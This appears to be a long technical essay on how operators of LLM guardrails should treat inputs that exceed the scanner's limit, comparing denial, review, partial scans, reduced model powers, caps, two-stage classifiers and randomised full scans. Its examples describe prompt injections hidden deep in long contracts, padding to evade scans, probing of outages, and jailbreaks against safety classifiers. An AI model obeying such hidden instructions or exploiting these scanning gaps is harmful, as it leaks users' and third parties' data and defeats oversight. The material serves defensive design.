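The document assistant's contracts are 99% harmless, but that alone doesn't justify skipping a scan. Most of what any guardrail scans is harmless, so the same reasoning would make every scan unnecessary. The damage that the harmful contracts do matters more. If the operator allows every contract whose first quarter looks clean, 15 or 16 violations a day reach the model. That is better than denying all the contracts only if a violation does less harm, on average, than refusing about 128 harmless contracts. The share of harmful contracts may also rise once senders learn that long documents get through.

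Senders can make a document too long on purpose, but they don't usually choose when an outage happens. Refusing requests during an outage would also make the assistant turn away all 208 requests a minute during working hours, while refusing a long contract stops only that one request. Keeping the service running is therefore no reason to allow over-limit inputs. An operator who allows them needs a different reason, such as how useful the answers are to users.

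Even when the scanner is down, failing open becomes less safe over time, because senders can notice the outage. Someone who keeps submitting a prompt that the guardrail normally blocks will notice when it gets through.

Allowing inputs that can't be fully scanned is also reasonable only if the guardrail is in fact a supplementary safeguard. If a company lets its programmers use an outside coding assistant only because PolicyGuard checks their prompts for passwords, it would presumably rather have no assistant than an unchecked one.

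Other defences help only if they can catch what the scanner missed and don't fail along with it. A second scanner that also stops at 10,000 tokens leaves the same 30,000 unscanned. On Google's platform, Model Armor screens both prompts and responses, so one outage can remove both checks. Customers who use project-wide Model Armor settings can also run the platform's safety filters. But Google rejects requests that specify both those filters and a Model Armor template, so a request that specifies a template would seem to have only the model's built-in behaviour as a defence during an outage.

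Scanning the answer is probably the document assistant's best remaining defence. A 500-token answer fits easily within the scanner's limit, even when the contract is too long. This scan could stop the assistant from repeating Maria Jensen's diagnosis to the user. But the model would already have seen the diagnosis, which the operator's policy forbids, and the scan couldn't undo an email the model had already sent.

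### Conditions for allowing

Allowing an input that can't be fully scanned is easiest to justify when any damage would be small or reversible, or when the operator can recall the content before it does much harm. The operator should also know who sent the input, record every bypass and limit how many it allows.

An input that can't be fully scanned can do less damage if the protected system can only answer questions than if it can also send email. The operator can recall content only while it is somewhere the operator controls. For example, a mail provider can remove an unread message from a mailbox. But a model reads a contract within seconds, and by the time the operator deletes the conversation, the user has already read the answer.

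Knowing the sender lets the operator suspend an account, which discourages deliberate abuse. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes "an identity and trust-based framework" for deciding who gets fuller use of its models' hacking capabilities. Verified users get more help with defensive security work, but OpenAI still restricts requests that could enable real-world harm. Even a trusted sender can pass on an untrustworthy document. For example, a lawyer with a verified account may upload a contract that the other side wrote, with an instruction hidden on page 50.

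The record has to cover every way that unscanned content can get through. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, AISIX logs the reason for a bypass in the request's usage record and counts bypasses. But if a streamed answer exceeds the gateway's buffer and the operator has chosen to release such answers, AISIX doesn't record a bypass. Someone who watches only the count won't know that those answers went out unscanned.

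### Allow with a warning

Google Drive scans files of up to 100 MB for malware, but it can't scan some file types at all. If a scan fails, the user may get a message saying so, and Google advises caution when opening the file. *Is there a way to scan a large Google Drive PDF file*, a post on Apple's support forum, describes the warning for a PDF too large to scan. Recipients could get the file only by clicking "Download anyway". TitanFile, a file-sharing service, leaves files over 100 MB unscanned to avoid delays, and it also warns people who download them.

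A warning makes sense for downloads because the person who clicks is usually the one whose computer is at risk. They may know whether to expect the file, and they can scan it with their own antivirus software before opening it. But a general warning gives them little help in deciding whether to open the file, and people who see it often will probably click through, much as most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Once someone opens an infected file, the damage can start immediately, and deleting the shared copy doesn't clean the computer.

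The document assistant could warn users that it checked only the first quarter of a contract. A lawyer who received the contract from a stranger might then read the answer more sceptically. The warning is useless if the user planted the violation, or if a program uploads the contracts and ignores the message. It also doesn't help Maria Jensen, who never sees it.

### Allow now and scan later

Azure OpenAI can scan an answer while the user is reading it. By default, the service holds each stretch of text until the filter has approved it, so the answer appears in chunks. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes an asynchronous option, in which the service sends text as soon as the model produces it and scans it afterwards. If the filter finds a violation, it stops the answer. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the violating text, or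 roughly 170 words.

In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The filter detects protected text in a stretch of about 990 characters, but the service has already sent the whole stretch. Microsoft recommends that applications then remove the text from the screen. To help with this, the service keeps reporting how far the filter has read, so an application could also mark everything after that point as unchecked.

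Whether a delay of 1,000 characters matters depends on the violation. If an answer turns into a long set of dangerous instructions, the filter can cut it off before the important steps. A password or card number is so short that the user will have all of it before the signal arrives. Removing it from the screen doesn't help if the user has already copied it or a program has acted on it.

Customers may also lose legal protection for text that the asynchronous filter flags late. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* describes this protection, a promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims over a model's output.

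Microsoft (2023) first offered its asynchronous filter only to "approved, trusted customers", because it could let users see harmful text. By April 2026, any customer could turn it on. Microsoft still recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous filter for internal development tools and writing assistants.

Scanning an over-limit input later helps only if the later scan can cover more of it. The document assistant could allow contracts immediately and scan them in full overnight, but this would add the same 28% to total scanning as doing it beforehand. Users would only avoid the wait, which may be short. If each window took two-thirds of a second, 40 windows would take about 27 seconds in sequence and far less in parallel. Most lawyers would probably wait that long for an answer about a 60-page contract, so scanning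 first seems better here. An overnight scan would still let the operator suspend a sender or tell a user that an answer was unreliable.

Email is better suited to delayed scanning because a message may stay unread for hours. Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge* describes a Microsoft 365 feature that removes messages after delivery if updated threat data shows they are malicious. The feature searches the last 48 hours of delivered email. It quarantines malware whether or not the recipient has read the message, but acts on spam only if the message is unread. In 2026, Microsoft extended the feature to the Deleted Items folder.

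The feature can't undo what the recipient has already done. If someone has typed a password into a fake login page, the attacker still has the password after the email is removed. Microsoft doesn't notify users when it moves a message, so the victim may not realise they need to change their password. The feature also works only in Microsoft's cloud mailboxes, so it presumably can't remove a copy forwarded to another provider.

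Microsoft has become stricter about attachments. Its "Monitor" setting used to deliver messages with attachments and track what happened to detected threats. Microsoft retired this setting between February and May 2025 and switched the organisations using it to blocking.

Microsoft's *MDO Encrypted email attachment protection* (2026) announces a setting, off by default, that quarantines attachments the scanner can't open because they have a password. When it is on, recipients can release a message by entering the attachment's password, and Microsoft then scans the attachment just before release. This avoids the choice between blocking a legitimate file and allowing an unscanned one, because the recipient often has the password.

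### Pass on only the part that was scanned

An operator can also deliver the scanned part of an input and hold back the rest. Microsoft 365's Dynamic Delivery setting delivers the body of an email at once, with a placeholder for each attachment. Meanwhile, the scanner opens the attachments in a virtual environment to see what they do. According to Microsoft, this typically takes no more than 15 minutes, and recipients can preview most PDFs and Office documents in a safe mode while they wait. If an attachment is malicious, Microsoft quarantines the whole message. The Australian Signals Directorate chooses this setting in *Safe attachments*, part of a government blueprint for configuring Microsoft 365.

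In principle, no unscanned attachment reaches the recipient, so there is much less to recall. However, the recipient can act on the message body before the scan ends. Dynamic Delivery also can't replace attachments in some encrypted messages or in messages that an inbox rule moves to another folder. If the recipient forwards the message to someone without a Safe Attachments policy, that person gets the attachments with no scan or placeholder.

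AISIX does something similar with some of the streamed answers it holds for a guardrail. It removes pieces it can't parse, delivers the rest and logs a warning. If nothing scannable remains, it blocks the answer.

The document assistant could give its model only the first 10,000 tokens of each contract. The model would then receive no unscanned text, so a violation could reach it only if the scanner had scanned the passage and missed it. The main risk would be a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks whether an employment contract restricts where they can work afterwards. If the clause is equally likely to be anywhere, there is a 75% chance that it is in the missing part, and the model may answer that no restriction exists. A user who resigns because of that answer can't easily reverse the decision. The software should therefore tell the model that text is missing, and tell the user that the answer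 covers only the first 15 pages.

The operator could reduce this problem by choosing which 10,000 tokens to scan. A simple keyword search can find the windows that mention competitors or later employment, and the scanner can check those windows before the model receives them. This works less well when the answer depends on a definition that the search didn't find.

The software should pass on the exact text the scanner read, without counting out 10,000 tokens again. Different models divide text into tokens differently, so a second count could end at a later word and include text that wasn't scanned. Truncation is also a bad idea for commands. For example, "Delete all the files except the contracts" would delete the contracts too if it lost its last three words.

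### Allow with fewer powers

An operator can allow text that wasn't fully scanned but limit what the protected system can do after reading it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the 2026 safety documentation for a coding model, describes limits of this kind. Users can decide for each project which websites the agent may visit, if any, and the document recommends limiting access to trusted sites and safe HTTP methods, which are types of web request meant to read data without changing it. These limits don't depend on a scan, but an operator could apply similar ones automatically whenever a scan was incomplete.

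If a contract exceeds the scanning limit, the document assistant could answer questions about it but not send email, open links or read the user's other files. A hidden instruction to email the contract would then fail. Other hidden instructions could still distort the answer or make the model include a link that sends data to an attacker. If the user clicked that link, the operator couldn't get the data back.

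The restriction has to last as long as the contract stays in the conversation, because the model receives the contract again with every new question. If the assistant restored its email function for a short follow-up question, the hidden instruction could still work.

Another way to reduce powers is to use a less capable model. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers screen for dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the system blocks a biology request that triggers the classifier and sends it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes an option for developers that automatically retries a blocked request with Claude Opus 4.8 and marks the response to show what happened.

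Users of some later models can choose between this and a temporary denial. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the switch is on by default, but if a user turns it off, the conversation pauses instead. The user can then edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for computer security. Its *Cyber Safety* warns that OpenAI's systems may reroute suspicious-looking requests to GPT-5.2, including some from legitimate security professionals.

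These systems switch to a weaker model after a match, whereas an over-limit input has produced no match. Developers can therefore switch models during a conversation, but these systems are not evidence that anyone does so for unscanned text. Switching after a match makes mistakes less harmful. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once triggered a downgrade. In that case, an answer from a weaker model is probably better than a refusal.

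A weaker model is useful when the danger comes from what the stronger model knows or can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It wouldn't protect Maria Jensen, since even a much weaker model could read her diagnosis. A weaker model might also be easier to fool with hidden instructions, so removing the email function would be the better restriction for contracts.

Users should know when their service has been restricted. Anthropic at first silently lowered the quality of Fable 5's answers to people seeking help with training advanced language models. After a backlash, it replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional evaluators couldn't readily tell which model they were testing, and that Fable 5's fallback rate was 100% on one benchmark. Users of the document assistant could similarly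 blame the model for a poor answer if the assistant didn't tell them that it had restricted itself because of the contract's length.

### Limit how many get through

An operator who allows unscanned inputs can cap how many get through. The software counts those it has allowed in the past hour and denies any more once the count reaches the limit. AISIX's running count of bypasses could provide this figure, although *Guardrail Behavior* suggests using it for alerts and doesn't describe an automatic switch to denial.

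Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 padded documents an hour to the 250 contracts that the document assistant normally receives. The first quarter of each padded document is clean, and the padded documents arrive evenly mixed with the ordinary contracts.

| Cap per hour | Contracts allowed in an ordinary hour | Documents allowed during the attack | Of these, ordinary contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
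| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 300 | 250 | 300 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 24 |
| None | 250 | 10,250 | 250 |

A cap of 300 has no effect in an ordinary hour and stops 97% of the attacker's documents. A cap of 100 would refuse 60% of the contracts on an ordinary day, so it would mostly act as a denial rule.

The attacker still gets 293 documents through in an hour and uses up nearly the whole allowance, so the assistant refuses almost all the ordinary contracts. A limit of five documents per sender would hold the attacker to five, but someone with 60 accounts could still use up all 300. Per-sender limits therefore depend on new accounts being hard to get.

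How the software counts unscanned inputs also matters. If the count resets on the hour, a sender can submit 300 documents at 9:59 and another 300 at 10:00, which a rolling 60-minute count would prevent. If the assistant runs on ten servers that count separately, the real limit is 3,000. If the software can't read the count, it should deny unscanned inputs, because otherwise a second fault would remove the cap.

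Outages need a separate cap. At 208 requests a minute, an outage would use up a cap of 300 unscanned requests in about a minute and a half, and the assistant would then refuse everyone. To keep the service running through a ten-minute outage, the operator would have to allow 2,080 unscanned requests. A cap that high for contracts would let through more than eight times the normal hourly number.

A cap limits how many violations can reach the model in an hour, but not how much damage a single one can do. No cap above zero can stop the first harmful input, or a sender who submits one an hour. On an ordinary day, the cap of 300 would let through the same 15 or 16 violations as no cap. If one leaked document would be unacceptable, the operator should deny over-limit inputs from the start.

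## How should an operator choose between the three?

If the document assistant can scan a contract in full, the operator doesn't have to choose between denying it, reviewing it and allowing it partly unscanned. The operator should therefore look first for practical ways to scan more, and compare the drawbacks of the three options only for inputs that are still over the limit.

### Two-stage scanning

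In two-stage scanning, a scanner that uses little compute reads everything, and a second scanner that uses more reads only what the first one flags. Suppose the first scanner uses 1 unit of compute per window, the second uses 20, and the first flags 5% of windows. The average is then 1 + 0.05 × 20, or 2 units per window, a tenth of what running the second scanner on everything would use.

The drawback is that a violation the cheap scanner misses never reaches the expensive one. If the cheap scanner catches 95% of violations and the expensive one recognises 90% of those it receives, together they catch 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9).

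Suppose the assistant currently uses the scanner that takes more units per window. Reading the first ten windows of a contract takes 200 units and catches 22.5% of the violations, if they fall at random places. Two-stage scanning of all 40 windows would take 80 units and catch 85.5%, so it is better on both measures for contracts.

Two-stage scanning would be cheaper but worse for the 98,000 short requests, which the expensive scanner already reads in full. If 1% of those requests also contain a violation, the assistant would miss 44 more violations a day among them and catch only about 13 more in the contracts. An operator who can afford it should use two stages for the contracts and keep the expensive scanner for the short requests.

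The expensive scanner should also reread only the flagged windows. If each window has an independent 5% chance of being flagged by the cheap scanner, 87% of contracts will have at least one flagged window. Rereading all of those contracts in full would raise the average cost to about 737 units per contract, close to the 800 for running the expensive scanner on everything.

Anthropic has built a system of this kind to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the system, paying testers to attack each one. They counted a weakness as serious if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

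| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attack queries | Production queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a cheaper classifier first | 27.8% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

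In the third version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the second, which received about 10% of the traffic. Because the first classifier ran on everything, it still accounted for about 77% of the total compute, so any large further saving had to come from there.

The fourth version replaces that classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the protected model has already produced while processing the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the larger of two openly available Google models would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the smaller model as a separate scanner would take 8 billion. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% to the second stage. For those conversations, the system combines the scores from the probe and the second-stage classifier in nearly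 equal parts, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the compute required, compared with 23.7% for the original, and its refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% in the original system's published results. That rate is about 32% lower than the 0.073% in the table, and the plain two-stage version refused even less. The differences in robustness are also uncertain, because testers found only 13, two, five and one serious weaknesses in the four versions. Experts outside the paid programme later found attacks on the third version that worked across the forbidden questions, though only with much effort and automated tools.

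Few operators can copy the probe, because it needs access to the model's internal calculations, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have. The probe also works only after the model has read the text, so it could stop the document assistant from answering but couldn't keep Maria Jensen's diagnosis from the model. Cunningham and colleagues cut texts to 20,000 tokens, half the length of a contract, when they tested probe designs.

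### Scanning text as it arrives

A streaming scanner reads text as it arrives and keeps updating its result, so it can start before it has the whole input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system, which filtered answers this way. The newer classifiers read each batch of tokens in the context of everything before it, reusing stored calculations instead of starting again. The probe keeps only a running average of its scores from one token to the next, so its own memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text.

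The average also prevents one odd token from stopping an answer. A streaming scanner has many chances to be wrong, and a single flag blocks everything that follows. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly flagged, the scanner would interrupt 98% of 40,000-token texts.

It's also hard to train a scanner to judge text that hasn't ended. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question, and only one later becomes harmful. Each training label covers a whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could give the opening a low score with almost no penalty. In their tests, this weighting and the averaging worked better together than either alone.

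The document assistant could scan a contract while the user uploads it, which would save memory and shorten the wait. It would still have to process all 40,000 tokens, so streaming doesn't help if the scanning budget is meant to limit cost. The software should also hold the text until the scan ends, because "no match so far" covers only the part already scanned.

### Raising the limit

Raising the scanning limit, where a product allows it, may cost very little. AWS charges $0.60 per million requests for its web firewall. For services with an adjustable limit, the operator can raise it from the default 16 KB to 32, 48 or 64 KB. Each additional 16 KB scanned adds $0.30 per million requests, charged only for requests with bodies over 16 KB. A 64 KB limit would add about five cents a month to the bill for the document assistant's 60,000 monthly contracts, but the firewall would still scan only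 just over a third of each contract.

False alarms can be a much bigger problem. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) announced that the company's firewall now scanned up to 1 MB of each request on every plan. Cloudflare then reversed the change for paying customers, returning the limit to 8 KB on the Professional and Business plans and 128 KB on Enterprise. *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) attributes the reversal to a surge in false alarms, particularly from two of Cloudflare's main rule sets, but gives no figures.

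Free plans kept the 1 MB limit because they had no such increase in false alarms, so by default Cloudflare scans more of a long request to a free customer's site than to a paying customer's. Paying customers can ask for the higher limit. Some increase in false alarms was predictable, because a rule that sometimes matches harmless text by chance has 128 times as many bytes to match in 1 MB as in 8 KB.

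The same rollout led to Cloudflare's 25-minute outage that day, although the larger buffer didn't directly cause it. According to Cloudflare's post-mortem, engineers were introducing the buffer gradually so that they could stop if something went wrong. But one of their testing tools couldn't handle the new size, and they switched it off through a different system, which sends changes to every server within seconds.

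The tool relied on a firewall rule that ran another set of rules. Cloudflare had a standard procedure for disabling rules in an emergency, but had never used it on a rule of this type. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read the results of the rules it hadn't run. Those results didn't exist, so the proxy returned an error for nearly every request to the affected sites. The code couldn't handle a check that hadn't run, and a similar fault makes other software report unscanned content as clean.

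An operator who raises a limit should test everything that handles the longer text, including its testing tools and logs, and introduce any workaround as gradually as the new limit. It also helps to run the longer scan for a week, recording matches without blocking anything, so that the operator can count the false alarms before they affect users.

### Comparing the expected costs

For inputs that remain over the limit, the operator can estimate the average cost of each disposition. Let p be the probability that the input contains a violation, H the harm if a violation gets through, and D the loss from denying a harmless input. R is the cost of a review, including the user's wait, and r is the share of violations that reviewers catch. The expected costs per input are:

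- **Allow:** pH
- **Deny:** (1 − p)D
- **Review:** R + (1 − r)pH

The review formula assumes that reviewers never refuse a harmless input. If they do, the operator should add the loss from those refusals.

If 1% of contracts contain a violation and senders don't place it to avoid the scan, p is 0.78% for a contract whose first quarter looks clean. The table uses the unrounded value, 155 in 19,955. Suppose a review costs $5 and catches 80% of violations. The best choice then depends on H and D. The values of H, D, R and r here are invented.

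| Harm from a violation (H) | Loss from a wrongful denial (D) | Allow | Deny | Review | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $2 | $0.78 | $1.98 | $5.16 | Allow |
| $500 | $2 | $3.88 | $1.98 | $5.78 | Deny |
| $1,000 | $20 | $7.77 | $19.84 | $6.55 | Review |

Review is the cheapest choice only for a middle range of harm. It costs less than allowing when pH is more than R/r, which here is $6.25. Review also costs $6.25 at that point, and more above it, so it can't be the cheapest choice if denial costs less than that. D therefore has to be at least about $6.30 for review to be worth considering. With D at $20, allowing is cheapest when the harm is below about $800, review is cheapest from there to about $9,600, and denial is cheapest above that, because the violations that reviewers miss become too expensive.

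The figures for review are also optimistic. At $50 an hour, $5 pays for six minutes, enough for a person to read about 5% of a contract. A full two-hour reading would cost $100, making review more expensive than both alternatives in all three cases. In the third case, review is cheaper than allowing only if reviewers catch at least 64% of violations. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, review would cost $11.71 per contract and allowing would be cheaper.

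The operator can change some of these numbers before choosing. Disabling the assistant's email function while it handles a long contract might reduce H from $500 to $100, which would make the second case the same as the first. Making it easy for users to resubmit a contract in parts might reduce D from $20 to $2, and denial would then be the cheapest choice in the third case.

### How the choice changes the traffic

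The comparison above holds p fixed, but p can change once senders learn the policy. Suppose the assistant allows long contracts after a partial scan, and this raises p to 5%. In the first case, allowing then costs $5.00 and denying costs $1.90, so the best choice changes from allowing to denying. In the third case, review remains the cheapest at $15, compared with $19 for denying and $50 for allowing.

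Allowing and denying cost the same when pH = (1 − p)D, which gives a break-even probability of

p = D / (D + H)

In the first case, the threshold is 2/102, or 1.96%. It wouldn't take many people to push p that high. Of the roughly 2,000 contracts that pass the partial scan each day, 15 or 16 already contain a violation. With 24 more violating contracts a day, denial would have the lower expected loss, and about 89 more would bring p to 5%. If each person sends one request a day, 89 people are fewer than one in a thousand of those who send the assistant short requests.

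If the operator switches to denial, those senders gain nothing from long documents and may stop sending them. The remaining contracts are then nearly all harmless, so allowing them looks better again. An operator who always chose the best disposition for last month's traffic could keep switching back and forth. Game theorists have studied this kind of cycle since the 1960s, and their usual solution is to make the inspector's choice partly random.

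### Deterring violations with random full scans

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector can check only some of what another party does, and that party may gain by breaking the rules. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) works out how to use a fixed number of inspections under a treaty, for example on items from an assembly line or on tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

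The document assistant could scan a random share of its contracts in full and suspend senders who include violations. Let s be that share, d the scanner's detection rate, g what a sender gains from a violation that gets through, and c the penalty if the scanner catches it. The sender gets g with probability 1 − sd and loses c with probability sd. Breaking the rules doesn't pay if

s > g / (d(g + c))

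With a gain of 1, a penalty of 9 and a detection rate of 0.9, s has to be more than 1 / (0.9 × 10), or about 11%. This applies a condition from *Applications of Inspection Games*. Avenhaus (2004) derives it for arms control, where a state obeys a treaty if its chance of escaping detection is low enough. Scanning 12% of the contracts in full would increase the assistant's total scanning by about 3%, compared with 28% for scanning them all.

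The result depends heavily on the penalty:

| Penalty, if the gain is 1 | Share of contracts to scan in full |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | 11% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 0 | No share is enough |

If senders can open a new account in a minute, suspending the old one barely penalizes them. Even if the assistant scanned every contract, they would still have a 10% chance of success each time and no reason to stop. Scanning everything also fails to deter senders if a successful violation is worth 100 to them and the penalty is still 9. The penalty may also fall on someone who uploaded another person's document without knowing what was in it.

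A lower detection rate also weakens the deterrent. If the scanner catches only 25% of violations in long texts, the necessary share rises from 11% to 40%.

False alarms may also lead the operator to punish innocent people. If full scans wrongly flag 18% of harmless contracts, scanning 240 a day would flag about 43. A person should confirm each match before anyone loses an account. Otherwise, honest users would risk the same penalty and gain less from being honest, which would raise the necessary share to about 14%.

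Senders also shouldn't be able to predict which contracts the assistant will scan in full. Avenhaus describes how Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. In his model, passengers dodge fares just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of inspection. He suggests that the shortfall arose partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. Similarly, senders might notice that full scans take longer and cancel slow uploads, so the assistant should finish the scan even if the upload is cancelled.

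A fixed daily quota of full scans is risky if senders can tell when it runs out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than days and faces a violator who can count the inspections. Suppose there is one inspection for three days, and a violator loses as much by being caught as they gain by succeeding. The inspector's best plan is to inspect with probability 1/4 on the first day, 1/3 on the second and 1 on the third, stopping once the inspection is used. But if the inspection happens on the first day, the violator is safe on the other two.

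von Stengel shows that these probabilities stay the same however many violations the other party plans, and whether or not some have already succeeded. That is useful to a guardrail's operator, who doesn't know what was in the contracts that nobody scanned. He also builds on a result from 1966 by Michael Maschler, another game theorist. If the inspector can commit to the random schedule in advance and the other party believes it, that party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. The assistant's operator could therefore publish the 12% rate, as long as the software draws separately for each contract and has no daily quota to exhaust.

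### Choosing which inputs get the stronger scan

Scanning every type of input at the same random rate can waste scarce capacity. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) introduced threat screening games for airport security. In these games, a screener has several methods, which differ in strength and have limited capacity. The screener assigns methods at random, with different probabilities for each category of passenger. An attacker observes these probabilities, then chooses a time, an attack method and a category of passenger to pose as. The screener tries to make the attacker's best option as harmless as possible.

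Suppose the document assistant receives 2,000 contracts a day and can fully scan 500 of them. It can send email in 500 of the conversations, where a violation does 3 units of harm. In the other 1,500, it can only answer questions, and a violation does 1 unit. The scanner again catches 90% of violations in the contracts it reads in full, and senders place the violations after the first quarter of each contract.

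| How the operator uses the 500 scans | Share scanned with email | Share scanned without email | Expected harm from the attacker's best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same rate for all | 25% | 25% | 2.33 |
| All on conversations with email | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Rates that make both options equally bad for the attacker | 77% | 8% | 0.93 |

The second plan does not protect ordinary conversations, so an attacker would move to those. Under the third plan, the attacker would gain nothing by moving.

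Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated airports. Plans based on both the passenger's risk level and the flight did better than plans that used only risk or treated everyone alike, because the simpler plans left some flights exposed. Brown and colleagues generated the payoffs at random, so the simulations don't show how much a real airport, let alone a guardrail, would gain.

An attacker may also choose a busy time to attack. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that crowding can force screeners to use a faster but less effective method on high-risk passengers. The paper's approach is to decide how to screen each person based on current queue lengths. If the document assistant scans fewer contracts when the scanner is busy, it therefore needs a minimum scanning rate for the most dangerous ones.

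### Choosing with uncertain numbers

Operators rarely know H. They may have no record of the harm from undetected violations, and a few violations can account for most of the harm. Suppose 999 violations in 1,000 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, so H, the average, is about $1,100. If the assistant allowed every contract that passed the partial scan for a month, about 465 violations would get through, and there is a 63% chance that none of them would be a $1 million violation. In that case, the operator would conclude that H is $100 and keep allowing these contracts, although denying them would be much cheaper at the true average of $1,100.

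D is also hard to measure, because people who give up after a refusal seldom explain what they lost. The operator can at least count how many split the document and try again, and how many never come back. It can measure reviewers' detection rate more easily, by planting violations. It mostly has to guess the gain and penalty for a sender, because it doesn't know what a violation is worth to the person who attempts it.

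Random full scans help the operator estimate p as well as deter violations. If the assistant fully scanned 12% of contracts, it would scan about 7,200 a month and catch roughly 65 of the 72 violations in them. With that many catches, the operator could estimate p to within about 25% of its true value, if they know the scanner's detection rate.

Operators often don't need exact values, because the choice between allowing and denying depends only on p and the ratio of H to D. When p is 0.78%, the break-even point is where one leaked health record is as bad as turning away 128 lawyers. An operator who can't put a dollar figure on either may still be able to judge which is worse.

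If even that is too uncertain, the operator can reasonably choose based on what caused the gap, whether the harm can be reversed, and whether the sender is trusted. In the table below, a trusted sender is someone the operator can identify and who would lose something valuable if suspended.

| Why the scan is incomplete | Reversible harm, trusted sender | Reversible harm, unknown sender | Irreversible harm, trusted sender | Irreversible harm, unknown sender |
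| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The input is too long | Allow with fewer powers, and scan a random share in full | Pass on only the scanned part, or deny | Review if someone can read the unscanned part in time; otherwise deny | Deny |
| The scanner cannot decode the file | Ask for a readable copy; if there is none, allow with a warning | Deny, and ask for a readable copy | Ask for a readable copy; review if a person can open the file; otherwise deny | Deny |
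| The scanner is down or too slow | Allow up to a cap, and scan later | Allow up to a lower cap, for a short time | Hold until the scanner is back, and review urgent inputs | Deny until the scanner is back |

The table's rules are more lenient for outages because senders don't usually cause them. If someone is flooding the scanner, though, the operator should treat unknown senders as strictly as it would when an input is too long.

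The table has no row for content that never reaches the scanner, because a guardrail can't deny or review what it never receives. The operator has to find the path that content takes and either close it or route it through the guardrail. The table also doesn't suit commands that are dangerous to refuse, such as one that stops a machine. For these commands, D may be larger than H, which puts the break-even above 50%, so it can be right to allow a command that is probably a violation.

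## What should the audit record show?

The audit record should show both what the scanner read and what the system did, so that an operator can check later whether the guardrail followed its policy for over-limit inputs. Above all, the record must distinguish "not scanned" from "clean", so a blank field, a default value or a missing entry should never count as "clean".

### The fields an investigator needs

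Suppose someone complains that the assistant's model processed a forbidden passage in a contract three weeks ago. An investigator would want to know how long the contract was, which parts the scanner scanned, what it found, and why it stopped. They would also want to know which limit and rules applied that day, what the system did with the contract, and whether anyone checked the unscanned parts afterwards.

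The table gives a full record for one such contract, with invented values. The operator allows long contracts from known senders but switches off some of the assistant's powers. It also scans a random share of these contracts in full overnight.

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Record number and time | 48,213; 6 October, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Sender | Account 5512, identity verified |
| Fingerprint | A code calculated from the contract's text, which changes if the text changes |
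| Total size | 40,000 tokens (180,000 bytes) |
| Contract scanner: outcome | No match after a partial scan |
| Contract scanner: tokens read | 1 to 10,000 |
| Contract scanner: tokens not read | 10,001 to 40,000 |
| Reason for the gap | Input exceeds the token limit |
| Limit in force | 10,000 tokens |
| Versions | Scanner 3.2; policy 17 |
| Disposition | Allow, with email, links and other files switched off |
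| Deciding rule | Policy 17, rule 4: long input, known sender |
| Tokens sent to the model | 1 to 40,000 |
| Answer scanner: outcome | No match after a full scan (500 of 500 tokens) |
| Later scan | 7 October, 02:40 UTC: read all 40,000 tokens; match in tokens 31,204 to 31,260 |
| Later review | 7 October, 09:15 UTC: reviewer 4 read tokens 30,500 to 32,000 and confirmed the violation |

Listing the token ranges scanned is more useful here than giving a percentage, because "25% scanned" could mean the first 10,000 tokens or ten windows spread through the contract. The ranges show that the scanner hadn't read the forbidden passage when the assistant allowed the contract, so the operator needs more coverage. If the passage had been at token 5,000, the scanner would have read it without detecting it, and the operator would need a better scanner.

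The reason for the gap should be specific, because a general code such as "incomplete" would mix long contracts with outages.

Recording the scanner's version with each result lets an operator find every result that an outdated scanner produced. One of the security tools that Evron examined reuses a language model's old verdicts without checking whether the tool itself has changed. After an update, it can therefore return the old "clean" result for scanned code that hasn't changed.

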